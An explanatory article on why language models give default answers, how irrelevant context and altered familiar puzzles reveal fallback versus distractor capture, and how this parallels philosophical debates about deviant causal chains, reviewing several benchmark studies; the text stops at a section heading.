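# When distraction makes a language model fall back on a default answer that happens to be right

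## What are default answers, and what is it for a goal to guide an answer?

A default answer is the answer a language model tends to give when the details of the problem have little influence on its output. For example, a chat assistant asked for a random number between 1 and 10 will very probably say 7. Researchers know default answers mainly through the errors they cause, but a default can also be right, in which case the model gives the correct answer without having worked it out. Philosophers of action have long discussed a similar puzzle, in which a person's body does exactly what the person wanted and yet the person did not do it.

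### From a prompt to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The user's text is called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the textbook's example, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33 and "your" with probability 0.15. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

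A language model produces answers to questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after that. No separate step checks why a token is probable. A token may be probable because the network has worked through the problem or because it usually follows questions of this sort, and the output looks the same either way.

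The probabilities come from training. In the main stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. Suppose that 70% of the yes-or-no questions in the text have the answer "yes", and that the network cannot yet tell which ones. It then gets the lowest average penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 every time. If the program always picks the most probable token, it will answer "yes" to every question, even though only 70% of the answers in the text were "yes".

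Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, make the general point: for a predictor that does not understand the context, the best strategy is to predict each word at its overall frequency. They also show how to write a model's prediction as a product of two parts:

p(y | context) ∝ exp(w<sub>y</sub> · φ(context)) × exp(b<sub>y</sub>)

Here y is a candidate token, φ(context) is the network's numerical summary of the text so far, w<sub>y</sub> is a list of weights for that token, and b<sub>y</sub> is a number that stays the same whatever the prompt. In an invented example, the fixed part favours "yes" over "no" by 7 to 3, and the details of the question favour "no" by 10 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 7 to 30 for "yes" against "no", so "no" wins. If something weakens the details' contribution to 2 to 1, the product is 7 to 6 and "yes" wins,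 even though the details still favour "no".

The formula is an idealisation. Meister and colleagues put word frequencies into the fixed term of translation models by hand. When they didn't, the term hardly changed during training, which suggests that networks store frequency in other parameters. A trained model therefore need not have a separate component that holds its defaults.

There is good evidence that language models learn word frequencies first. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) followed four models through training and found that the predictions of all four approached plain word frequencies early on, before moving away to reflect other information. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same order in over 1,400 snapshots of models with three architectures and up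 to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions tracked the frequency of single words first, then that of pairs, then that of longer sequences. Three simple quantities (a word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

That figure shows how seldom the word that usually comes next in ordinary text differs from the word that a full understanding of the sentence would predict. Because the two are often the same, a close statistical fit does not show that the models do nothing more than predict the usual next word.

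### Frequent labels, favourite numbers and famous puzzles

When a task offers a fixed set of labels, the default tends to be a common one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. Their prompt contained two short film reviews, one labelled Negative and one labelled Positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, whereas a model with no default would give each label 50%. On a sorting task with fourteen equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and it tended to choose labels more often when their names were more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

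The examples in a prompt can also shift the default. When three of four sample reviews were Positive but the last was Negative, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative. The figures are old and current models will have different ones, but an empty input still shows which answer a model gives when there is no problem to solve.

Defaults also occur where the answer could be any word or number. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3, asked for facts about the world, often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rarely mentioned one. Requests for random numbers show the effect most clearly, because nothing in the request favours one number over another. Earlier work had counted repeated answers, but Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability of every integer for 18 families of openly available models. For the range 1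 to 10, the most probable number was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format. For 1 to 100, it was most often 42, though the models agreed much less. One small Google model, asked for a number from 1 to 30 and given the opening "Answer:" to continue, put almost all its probability on 17.

Default answers also appear when a model is sampled repeatedly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 study, a model gave 42 in 78% of requests for a number up to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for a number up to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model fell back on another default, giving 37 about half the time.

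Label defaults and number defaults are both usually classed as base-rate answers, meaning defaults that depend on how often an answer occurs in general. But number defaults also depend on instruction tuning, a later stage of training on questions and example answers. Ansari compared models before and after this tuning, and in all 15 usable pairs the tuned version spread its probability less evenly across numbers. Some untuned models gave all numbers nearly equal probability. The frequency of 42 in ordinary text therefore can't be the whole reason models favor it.

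A memorised answer, by contrast, comes up because the problem resembles one in the model's training data. Famous puzzles are the standard example. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting either leaves the difference between two colour counts unchanged or changes it by three. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so the difference between those counts must have been a multiple of three at the start. No two of the starting counts differ by a multiple of three.

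Malek and colleagues then changed the 13 to 15. Now the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off until all are maroon, so the answer is yes. This is easy to see from the numbers, but the text is almost identical to that of a puzzle whose well-known answer is no. Altering a puzzle in this way makes the correct answer differ from the memorised one. To check that a model could solve the easy problem, Malek and colleagues also wrote versions with the same logic but an unfamiliar story, such as one about football fans who change their allegiance when they meet.

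### Items on which the default is right

A problem is a congruent item when the default answer is correct, and an incongruent item when the default answer is wrong. If a model's default answer to the chameleon puzzle is "no", the original puzzle is a congruent item and the altered version is an incongruent item.

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is a sensible default for short distances, but here the person should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time. They pair the question with one in which the person is going the same distance to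 the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is right.

Whether an item is congruent depends on the model as well as the problem. Li and colleagues point out that a model might have learned that driving is the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. Such a model would get the car-wash question right and the gift-card question wrong. The car-wash question would then be the congruent item, and a researcher who tested the model only on car-wash questions would credit it with noticing that the car has to be there. Researchers therefore have to find out a model's default before calling any item congruent.

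A fallback occurs when a model gives its default answer because the computation specific to the problem broke down or never took place. A coinciding default is a default answer that the model reaches by fallback and that happens to be the one the goal requires. A correct answer on a congruent item is not necessarily a coinciding default, because the model may have worked the problem out and reached the same answer. In the formula above, the fixed part and the contextual part can both favour the right token, and we cannot tell from the token alone how much each contributed.

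### Davidson's climber

A person's arm can go up because they raise it, or because somebody tickles them in their sleep. The movement may be the same, but only the first is an action. According to the causal theory of action, the difference lies in what caused the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry calls this possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

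The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963. On his account, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause the action. The encyclopedia illustrates the causal part with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip reasonable, but Larry may have gone only for the haircut. In that case, on Davidson's account, the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not. A person can therefore have a goal that fits their behaviour without acting on that goal. Later philosophers mostly treated intentions as central, because intentions settle what a person is going to do in a way that desires do not.

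But a cause can produce its effect in an unusual way, and Davidson himself gave the best-known example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They make sense of the movement and also cause it, so under the simple theory it is an intentional action. Yet Davidson wrote that perhaps "he never chose to loosen his hold, nor did he do it intentionally".

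In Davidson's version, which Tännsjö (2009) quotes in full in *On deviant causal chains*, the climber has a want and a belief but has not yet decided anything. Later retellings often add an intention. In Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law*, a mountaineer intends to drop the man at some point and is unnerved merely by forming that intention. What he does is still not intentional, which blocks the reply that the original climber's loosening his grip failed to be an action only because he had no intention.

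Because of such cases, careful statements of the theory add that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry puts it. A causal chain that fails this condition is deviant. In basic deviance, the fault lies between the intention and the movement. The climber's hand moves as he had in mind, but because of how the movement was caused, he performs no action. In consequential deviance, the person acts as intended, and the fault lies between the movement and its result. In the encyclopedia's example, a nephew is intentionally driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he unintentionally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

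Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, tells two stories about Robyn, who wants her cat off the windowsill and intends to wave a hand in its face. In the first, the thought of how violently the cat might react makes her hand shake, and the cat sees the shaking hand and leaps off. This is basic deviance, because Robyn never carried out her intention to wave. In the second, a case of consequential deviance, she does wave, but before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly fitted ceiling fan and the crash frightens the cat away. The cat leaves the sill in both stories, as Robyn wanted, but she doesn't move it intentionally because, according to Barry, her intention did not appropriately guide what happened.

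Philosophers have proposed several accounts of "the right way", and none has become standard for basic deviance. One idea from that debate is useful here whether or not it succeeds as a general theory. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that when someone acts intentionally, the desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". In a language model, guidance means that a goal representation controls the output, so that the output would change suitably if the goal or the problem changed. A goal representation is whatever in the prompt or the model's internal state encodes what the output is supposed to achieve. If a model's advice switches from "drive" to "walk" when the errand changes from washing the car to buying a gift card, that is a sign of guidance. An answer that flips whenever someone rephrases the question does not change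 suitably, so it is sensitive to the prompt without being guided by the goal.

### The right output without the guidance

A distractor is material in the prompt that has no bearing on the correct answer. Suppose that a person wants a gift card from the car wash 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive in the middle of a long story about a cousin's wedding. A model could make the error called distractor capture, which is using the story in its answer, for instance by recommending a drive because the wedding guests drove. But the story might instead disrupt whatever computation would have connected the errand with the choice of transport. The model would then fall back on its default for short distances, "walk", which is correct here.

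A right answer doesn't show whether the model did what it was asked or only happened to produce the right output. The difference doesn't matter to the person with the gift card, but it matters to the next person, who sends the same story with a dirty car, gets the same advice to walk, and arrives at the car wash without the car.

This case has a similar structure to the climber's. If the model's output corresponds to the climber's movement, and what the user does with the output corresponds to the result of that movement, then the problem occurs before the output, as in basic deviance. In a counterpart of consequential deviance, the model would work out a route correctly, but the user would misread it and reach the right house by luck.

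The comparison assumes that something in or around the model serves as an intention. Whether artificial systems have intentions in the full sense is disputed. The *Agency* entry explains that philosophers who ascribe mental states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well have no obvious reason to withhold them from AI systems, but that the matter is far from obvious for those who require internal states with the right kind of content. The comparison needs only a goal representation that ordinarily helps to produce outputs that fit the goal, and that a fallback can bypass. An instruction in the prompt is not enough by itself, because it records what the user wants and, like Larry's wish for cream soda, may play no part in what happens. If a model had no such representation, its correct defaults would be right only by coincidence, and there would be no goal-guided action for them to fall short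 of.

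## Does irrelevant context push models towards default answers?

In the gift-card example, an irrelevant story about a wedding makes the model fall back on "walk". Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly shown that irrelevant text makes language models less accurate. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the models fell back on defaults, because a distractor can cause wrong answers in other ways.

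### What a distractor can do to an answer

Suppose a user asks a model what three tickets cost at 4 dollars each, and mentions that the theatre has 90 seats. In distractor capture, the model uses the 90 in its calculation. In an unsystematic error, the model tries to multiply 3 by 4 but makes a mistake, and might answer 7 on one attempt and 16 on another. In a fallback, the model gives the answer it tends to give when the numbers in the problem have little influence, perhaps 10 if that is a common total in problems about tickets.

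These errors produce different patterns of answers. If the theatre had 200 seats, a captured answer would probably change, while a default would stay the same. Unsystematic errors would be spread over many values. A default would also match the model's answer to a prompt that contains no real problem, like the "N/A" film review that Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.

Fallback lowers accuracy only on incongruent items, where the default answer is wrong. On a true/false test, for example, a model that falls back on "false" loses accuracy on the true statements but not on the false ones. Researchers can see this pattern only if they score the two labels separately or record what the wrong answers were. Most distraction studies report only how much accuracy fell, so readers have to infer the kind of error from other details.

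### One irrelevant sentence in school arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this research in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 fairly easy school arithmetic problems, using templates that varied the sentence's topic, the people in it and the size of its number. The resulting collection, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and the main experiments used a sample of 4,000. With a prompt that included a worked example, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence. It solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 original problems.

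One of their examples shows that the same distractor can have different effects under different prompts. A bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The distractor is an added sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. When the prompt told the model to break the problem into smaller questions, it used ten months as the life of a bar of soap and answered $960, which is a clear case of capture. When the prompt contained an ordinary worked example, the model copied the irrelevant sentence into its working but never used the ten. It multiplied $8 by 12 months and answered $96.

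The $96 could be a default, since people often multiply a price by twelve to work out a yearly cost. It could also be a slip, as the model may have lost track of the two months. Shi and colleagues list using the irrelevant number as a common error, so their data include capture, but we can't tell from a few examples how often the other types of error occurred.

Some evidence suggests that many of the errors were unstable. Shi and colleagues also drew 20 answers to each problem and took the most frequent one, which raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. The correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of the problems. If the irrelevant sentence had usually pushed the model towards one fixed default, that default would have won most of the votes and voting would have helped much less. The model may still have had a stable wrong answer for the problems that the vote got wrong.

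Accuracy was also lower when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size (80.7%). This fits capture, because a model is more likely to use material that looks relevant. But a sentence on the same topic might also disrupt the calculation more, so this is weaker evidence than a count of the wrong answers would be.

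### Long padding and the drift towards "False"

A default answer is much easier to see in a true/false task than in arithmetic, where the answer could be almost any number and the default is hard to predict. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) introduces a true/false task called FLenQA, in which every question depends on two facts. In one example, one paragraph places Ethan Washington in John's living room, another says the room has a marble floor, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. Other questions involve comparing people's ages or applying a simple logical rule.

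Levy and colleagues padded these texts to various lengths up to 3,000 tokens, well within the input limits of the five models they tested: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68. As the inputs grew longer, some models also increasingly favoured one label, typically "False", although exactly half of the correct answers were "True".

This drift is the clearest sign of fallback in the research on distraction. Levy and colleagues made sure the padding was irrelevant to the questions, so it gave the models no particular reason to answer "False", and unsystematic errors would have gone in both directions. But they report the drift only in "certain LLMs", so it does not explain the whole fall in average accuracy. Accuracy also fell because models increasingly replied that the text did not contain enough information, which Levy and colleagues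 counted as wrong.

Their comparison of different kinds of padding also suggests that capture was not the main problem. Some padding came from other questions of the same type, so a text about Ethan's room might contain paragraphs about other people in other rooms, which a model could confuse with the relevant ones. Other padding came from books. For most models, the book passages reduced accuracy more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capture were the main cause. Accuracy fell even when the padding consisted only of copies of the two relevant paragraphs, although the drop was smaller for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A long input can therefore reduce accuracy without containing any distractor.

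FLenQA also offers some indirect evidence that the models were no longer working the questions out properly. In some runs, Levy and colleagues asked the models to write out their steps before answering. With longer inputs, most models more often gave the answer before the steps, and the odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high when they did. The steps also included the two key sentences less often as inputs grew, and answers were more likely to be wrong when the steps left out either one. These are correlations, and a hard question might cause both the early answer and the error. Still, a model that answers before writing any steps has had less opportunity to work the answer out.

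When Levy and colleagues had the models predict the next word of the same passages, the models did better on longer inputs, even though they got worse at answering questions that required combining two facts from the text. Across the tests, next-word performance and accuracy on the questions had a strong negative correlation (−0.95). So the models were not worse at processing long text in general.

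Models may also drift towards "False" because they overlook a fact. In the logical-rule questions, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from the facts and the rule. A model that missed one of the facts would be correct to conclude from the rest that the statement does not follow. It would then be answering "False" by reasoning from incomplete evidence, rather than skipping the problem and giving a habitual answer. The replies about insufficient information fit this explanation well. The age comparisons fit it less well, because a missing fact there leaves the matter open and supports neither label. Counting the "False" answers separately for each type of question, among the models that drifted, would help to decide between the two explanations.

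Even if the models reasoned from missing evidence, their answers would still be defaults in one respect, because the relevant details of the question no longer influenced the output. FLenQA therefore gives good evidence that padding can move models towards a particular answer, but weaker evidence about what happens inside them.

### More distractors and longer solutions

GSM-IC adds only one sentence to each problem, so it can't show how the effect grows with more distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark of arithmetic problems generated from networks of quantities, only some of which are needed for the answer. The number of distractors can be varied from 1 to 15 and, separately, the number of solution steps from 2 to 5.

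Both made the problems harder, and the distractors did more damage when the solution was longer. On five-step problems, the model Grok-3-Beta produced entirely correct working 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% of the time with fifteen. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 26% and 2%. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to a power of the number of distractors, m:

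error rate ∝ m<sup>δ</sup>

The reported δ for Grok-3-Beta is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The fit can only be loose, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its mathematical form. With δ at 0.49, the error rate would be 3.8 times as high with fifteen distractors as with one, but the share of five-step problems with faulty working rose only from 57% to 81%.

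Yang and colleagues checked every step of the working, which gives more detail about the errors than a final score does. One of their measures, path accuracy, records whether the model used all the quantities it needed and no others. A model can fail this check either by using a distractor, which is capture, or by leaving out a necessary quantity, so path accuracy doesn't measure capture separately.

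Distractors may also cause unsystematic errors. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them. It found the right reasoning path in 41.3% of cases, but got both the path and the arithmetic right in only 35.9%. After training on problems with distractors, the figures were 74.7% and 73.2%. The model trained without distractors more often chose the right quantities and then miscalculated, which suggests that irrelevant material can interfere with simple arithmetic even when the model doesn't use it.

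The final answers held up better than the working. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format, which the models had picked up from worked examples. The small number of possible answers may also have helped. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which only the remainder after division by five counts, so every answer is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a model can quite easily reach the right one from the wrong working. Some of those correct answers could be defaults that happened to be right, but they could equally be lucky guesses or the result of errors that cancelled out. Distinguishing these would require knowing how often each model gave each of the five digits.

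### Distractors that turn up in the reasoning

Newer models often write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so researchers can look for the distractor there too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to eleven existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and safe behaviour. Some distractors were random documents or old chat conversations. Others, called hard negatives, were texts a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 48.0 with a hard negative.

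A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had the largest proportional fall, from 32.4 to 6.3. However, Lee and colleagues averaged the scores using the harmonic mean, which gives a lot of weight to the lowest ones. One of this model's tool-use scores dropped from 10.2 to 0.8, which alone pulls the average down sharply.

One of the eleven tests, BBQ, checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and a stereotype is a plausible default. DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ fell from 93.0 to 33.7 when hard negatives were added. The model may have fallen back on stereotypes or taken its answers from the distractors, and the score would be the same either way.

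Other measurements by Lee and colleagues point more towards capture. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors alone did not lead to longer outputs, so the models probably spent the extra words on material that looked relevant. We would expect a model that had stopped working on the problem to write less, although a long trace can still end in a default answer.

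Lee and colleagues also measured attention, which is how a network weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In a small Qwen model doing simple arithmetic, attention to the distractor was much higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Capture would produce this pattern, though attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences an output. The models' choice of words also became less certain as the number of hard negatives rose from zero to ten. That fits unsystematic error better than a strong default, which would tend to make the final answer more predictable.

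The most direct evidence of capture comes from images. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) edited 506 pictures from existing tests to add accurate details that were irrelevant to the question. People checked that the correct answers had not changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. In each of the two Qwen model families tested, the versions trained for reasoning lost a larger share of their original accuracy than the ordinary version did.

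Sun and colleagues then counted how often the models mentioned the added detail in their written reasoning. All ten models mentioned it more often when they answered wrongly. GPT-5, for example, mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. Sun and colleagues also give examples in which a model treats the detail as evidence for the wrong answer.

GPT-5 had already answered 18.4% of the questions wrongly with the original pictures, and the added details raised this only to 21.9%, so these figures don't show that the distractor caused more than half of its errors. In some cases GPT-5 may have mentioned the detail because the question was already hard for it. The selection method also favours capture, since the people who designed the model examples could choose details that led to a plausible wrong answer. Nearly half of GPT-5's wrong answers didn't mention the detail,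 but that doesn't establish fallback, because those answers could be defaults, slips or misreadings of the picture.

### An economics exam and its repeated wrong answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is probably not a random slip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this with 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each presented with and without an irrelevant passage, typically of about 37 words. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with settings meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible. With the passage, average accuracy fell from 0.622 to 0.491 when the prompt asked for an explanation, and from 0.552 to 0.436 when it didn't. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage.

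Akimitsu divided the models into those that reason at length by default, those that do so only when asked, and those with no such mode. All three groups lost similar amounts of accuracy. With the irrelevant passage, the models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often over the five attempts, while the five models without a reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often, even though they were wrong more often. Akimitsu concludes that the models without a reasoning mode settle on a single wrong answer, while the reasoning models switch between answers.

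The difference is real but small. On Akimitsu's scale, the models without a reasoning mode made about one fewer change of answer for every twelve sets of five attempts. A repeated wrong answer also may not be a default, since an irrelevant passage that misleads a model in the same way each time would produce an equally stable answer. Akimitsu's comparison used one passage per problem. Testing each problem with several different irrelevant passages could separate the two explanations by showing whether the wrong answer stays the same.

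Classifying the wrong answers would also help. In many textbook problems, a consumer does best by buying some of each good, but in others by spending everything on one. If an irrelevant passage made models give the more familiar kind of solution where it didn't apply, that would suggest fallback. If they put an irrelevant price into their equations, that would be capture. Akimitsu's main results record whether each answer was right, but not which wrong answer the model chose.

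Some other measurements could support either view. In the condition with explanations, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share in which the final answer followed from the written reasoning hardly changed (85.9% and 84.6%). Akimitsu takes this to mean that the passage diverts the reasoning, which then leads to the wrong answer. That would fit capture, but a model can also write a plausible derivation for an answer it was going to give anyway.

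The response lengths suggest the opposite. When the prompt did not ask for an explanation, the irrelevant passage made the models without a reasoning mode write about 13% less, as we would expect if they were cutting the work short. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found longer traces. But the 13% result comes from only five models, and the models that reason by default showed no such change. The exam results therefore rule out random error as the whole explanation but leave both capture and fallback possible.

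### Tests in which distractors did little harm

Not every experiment finds a large effect. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 openly available models a chain of four "if A then B" rules, plus the fact that starts the chain, and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. They added 1 to 128 irrelevant rules and used random strings as names so that the models could not rely on word meanings. Each model had 20 attempts at each number of irrelevant rules, and the test stopped early for most models once accuracy fell below 95%.

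Fifteen of the 16 models stayed at or above 95% with 32 irrelevant rules. The exception, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 90%. Nine models never fell below 95%, even with 128 irrelevant rules. Of the others, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 65% at 64 rules. Five more models first fell below 95% at 128 rules, and the weakest of those scored 80%. Larger models and reasoning models were not consistently better.

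These results are good evidence that irrelevant material doesn't always disrupt reasoning. A model can apparently cope with a lot of it when the problem is short and regular and the irrelevant rules share no names with the relevant ones. In GSM-IC, by contrast, the added sentences were often about the same people and topic as the problem.

However, the correct answer in this part of the benchmark is always "True", so a model that defaults to "True" could lose track of the chain completely and still get a perfect score.

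Another part of the benchmark gives this worry some empirical support. Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted a step in the middle of the chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long reasoning trace, scored zero or almost zero and usually answered "True". They may have followed the chain and ignored the contradiction, or they may have tended to answer "True" to questions of this kind. The prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, so the low scores don't prove that the models failed to detect the conflict. Repeating the distractor test with a link removed from the chain, so that "True" would be wrong, would show how much of the stability came from reasoning.

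A study of everyday generalisations has a similar problem. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on what logicians call default reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion that holds unless there is an exception. (This is unrelated to a model's default answer.) For instance, the models had to decide whether one can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, given that birds fly, Tweety is a bird and whales swim. The leading models of the time mostly ignored irrelevant premises like the one about whales and correctly said "yes".

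But Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusion followed with logical certainty. The correct answer to that question was "no", because "birds fly" can have exceptions. On questions of the whales-and-birds type, the 28 models averaged 73% when the correct answer was "yes" and 30% when it was "no". Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that some models may have been saying "yes" by default, though treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly" would produce the same answers. The high scores therefore overstate how well the average model could ignore irrelevant premises and reason from the rest.

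This evidence does not settle how the strongest current models behave. Akimitsu's August 2026 exam includes recent commercial models such as Qwen3.7 Max, which had the highest accuracy (0.79) and was among the least affected by the irrelevant passages. The November 2026 benchmark by Islam and colleagues covers only openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### How much of the evidence supports fallback?

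Of these eight studies, only FLenQA directly shows wrong answers moving towards one particular answer that the distractor did not suggest, and only in some of its five models. The economics exam results are consistent with fallback but don't establish it. The clearest evidence in GSM-IC and the image study is for capture, and *Lost in the Noise* mostly supports capture too. GSM-DC shows a mixture of wrong reasoning paths and arithmetic errors.

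The share of one study in eight is not an estimate of how often distracted models fall back on defaults. FLenQA used two labels, made each the correct answer equally often, and counted how often the models chose each one. Without all three, its drift towards "False" would have looked like an ordinary loss of accuracy. Where the correct answer is always "True" or "yes", a fallback on that answer can look like resistance to distraction. Altered puzzles avoid part of this difficulty because researchers know in advance that the default to look for is the well-known answer to the original puzzle.

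## What do altered versions of familiar puzzles show?

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still replies that the horse is called Friday has probably recognised the riddle and given its memorised answer.

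Researchers test models on altered puzzles like this one and count how often a model that gets the original right gets the altered version wrong. These prompts contain no distractor, so if anything stops a model from working out the answer, it is the familiar wording.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

The altered chameleon puzzle comes from Unpuzzles, a collection in which Malek and colleagues paired 97 well-known puzzles with versions edited to make the answer obvious. Another pair starts with 100 closed lockers. In the original, one person opens every locker, a second closes every second locker, a third changes the state of every third locker, and so on up to the hundredth person. Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number, and only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten square-numbered lockers end up open. In the altered version, only the first two people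 walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

All ten models in the main test did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals:

| Model | Original puzzles (% correct) | Altered puzzles (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
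| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

In Malek and colleagues' study, four people also read the solutions of eight of the models and marked any assumption or step that belonged to the original puzzle. (They left out o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer.) By their counts, about 82% of the wrong solutions contained such material, and about 45% reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Some correct solutions contained it too.

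The solutions show that a model can repeat a memorised argument along with a memorised answer. One puzzle in the collection is the Linda problem from psychology, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because anyone who fits the second description also fits the first. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 chose "bank teller". It explained correctly that two facts together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but neither option in the altered version combines two facts.

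A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve even the easy problem. In that case it should also fail when the same problem has an unfamiliar story, like the one about football fans. Malek and colleagues reworded 64 altered puzzles with short answers in this way and tested nine models on both versions. All nine did better on the reworded versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, and GPT-4o's rose from 33% to 52%. The familiar wording therefore seems to have caused some of the errors.

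The familiar wording did not cause all of the errors, since the models still got 38% of the reworded problems wrong. But seven of the nine models did better on the difficult original puzzles than on the easy problems in unfamiliar wording. That would be strange if they had solved the originals by reasoning alone.

How Malek and colleagues chose their items probably exaggerates both differences. Writers of the altered puzzles had to check that large models still got each one wrong, and try another edit if the models got it right. The scores in the table therefore don't estimate how often models would fail on an arbitrary edit to a famous puzzle. The reworded problems were selected in the opposite direction. Language models wrote them, and a problem was kept only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. This second filter can't have been very strict, because o1 wrote some of the problems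 and still got 41% of the set wrong.

### Riddles without a trick

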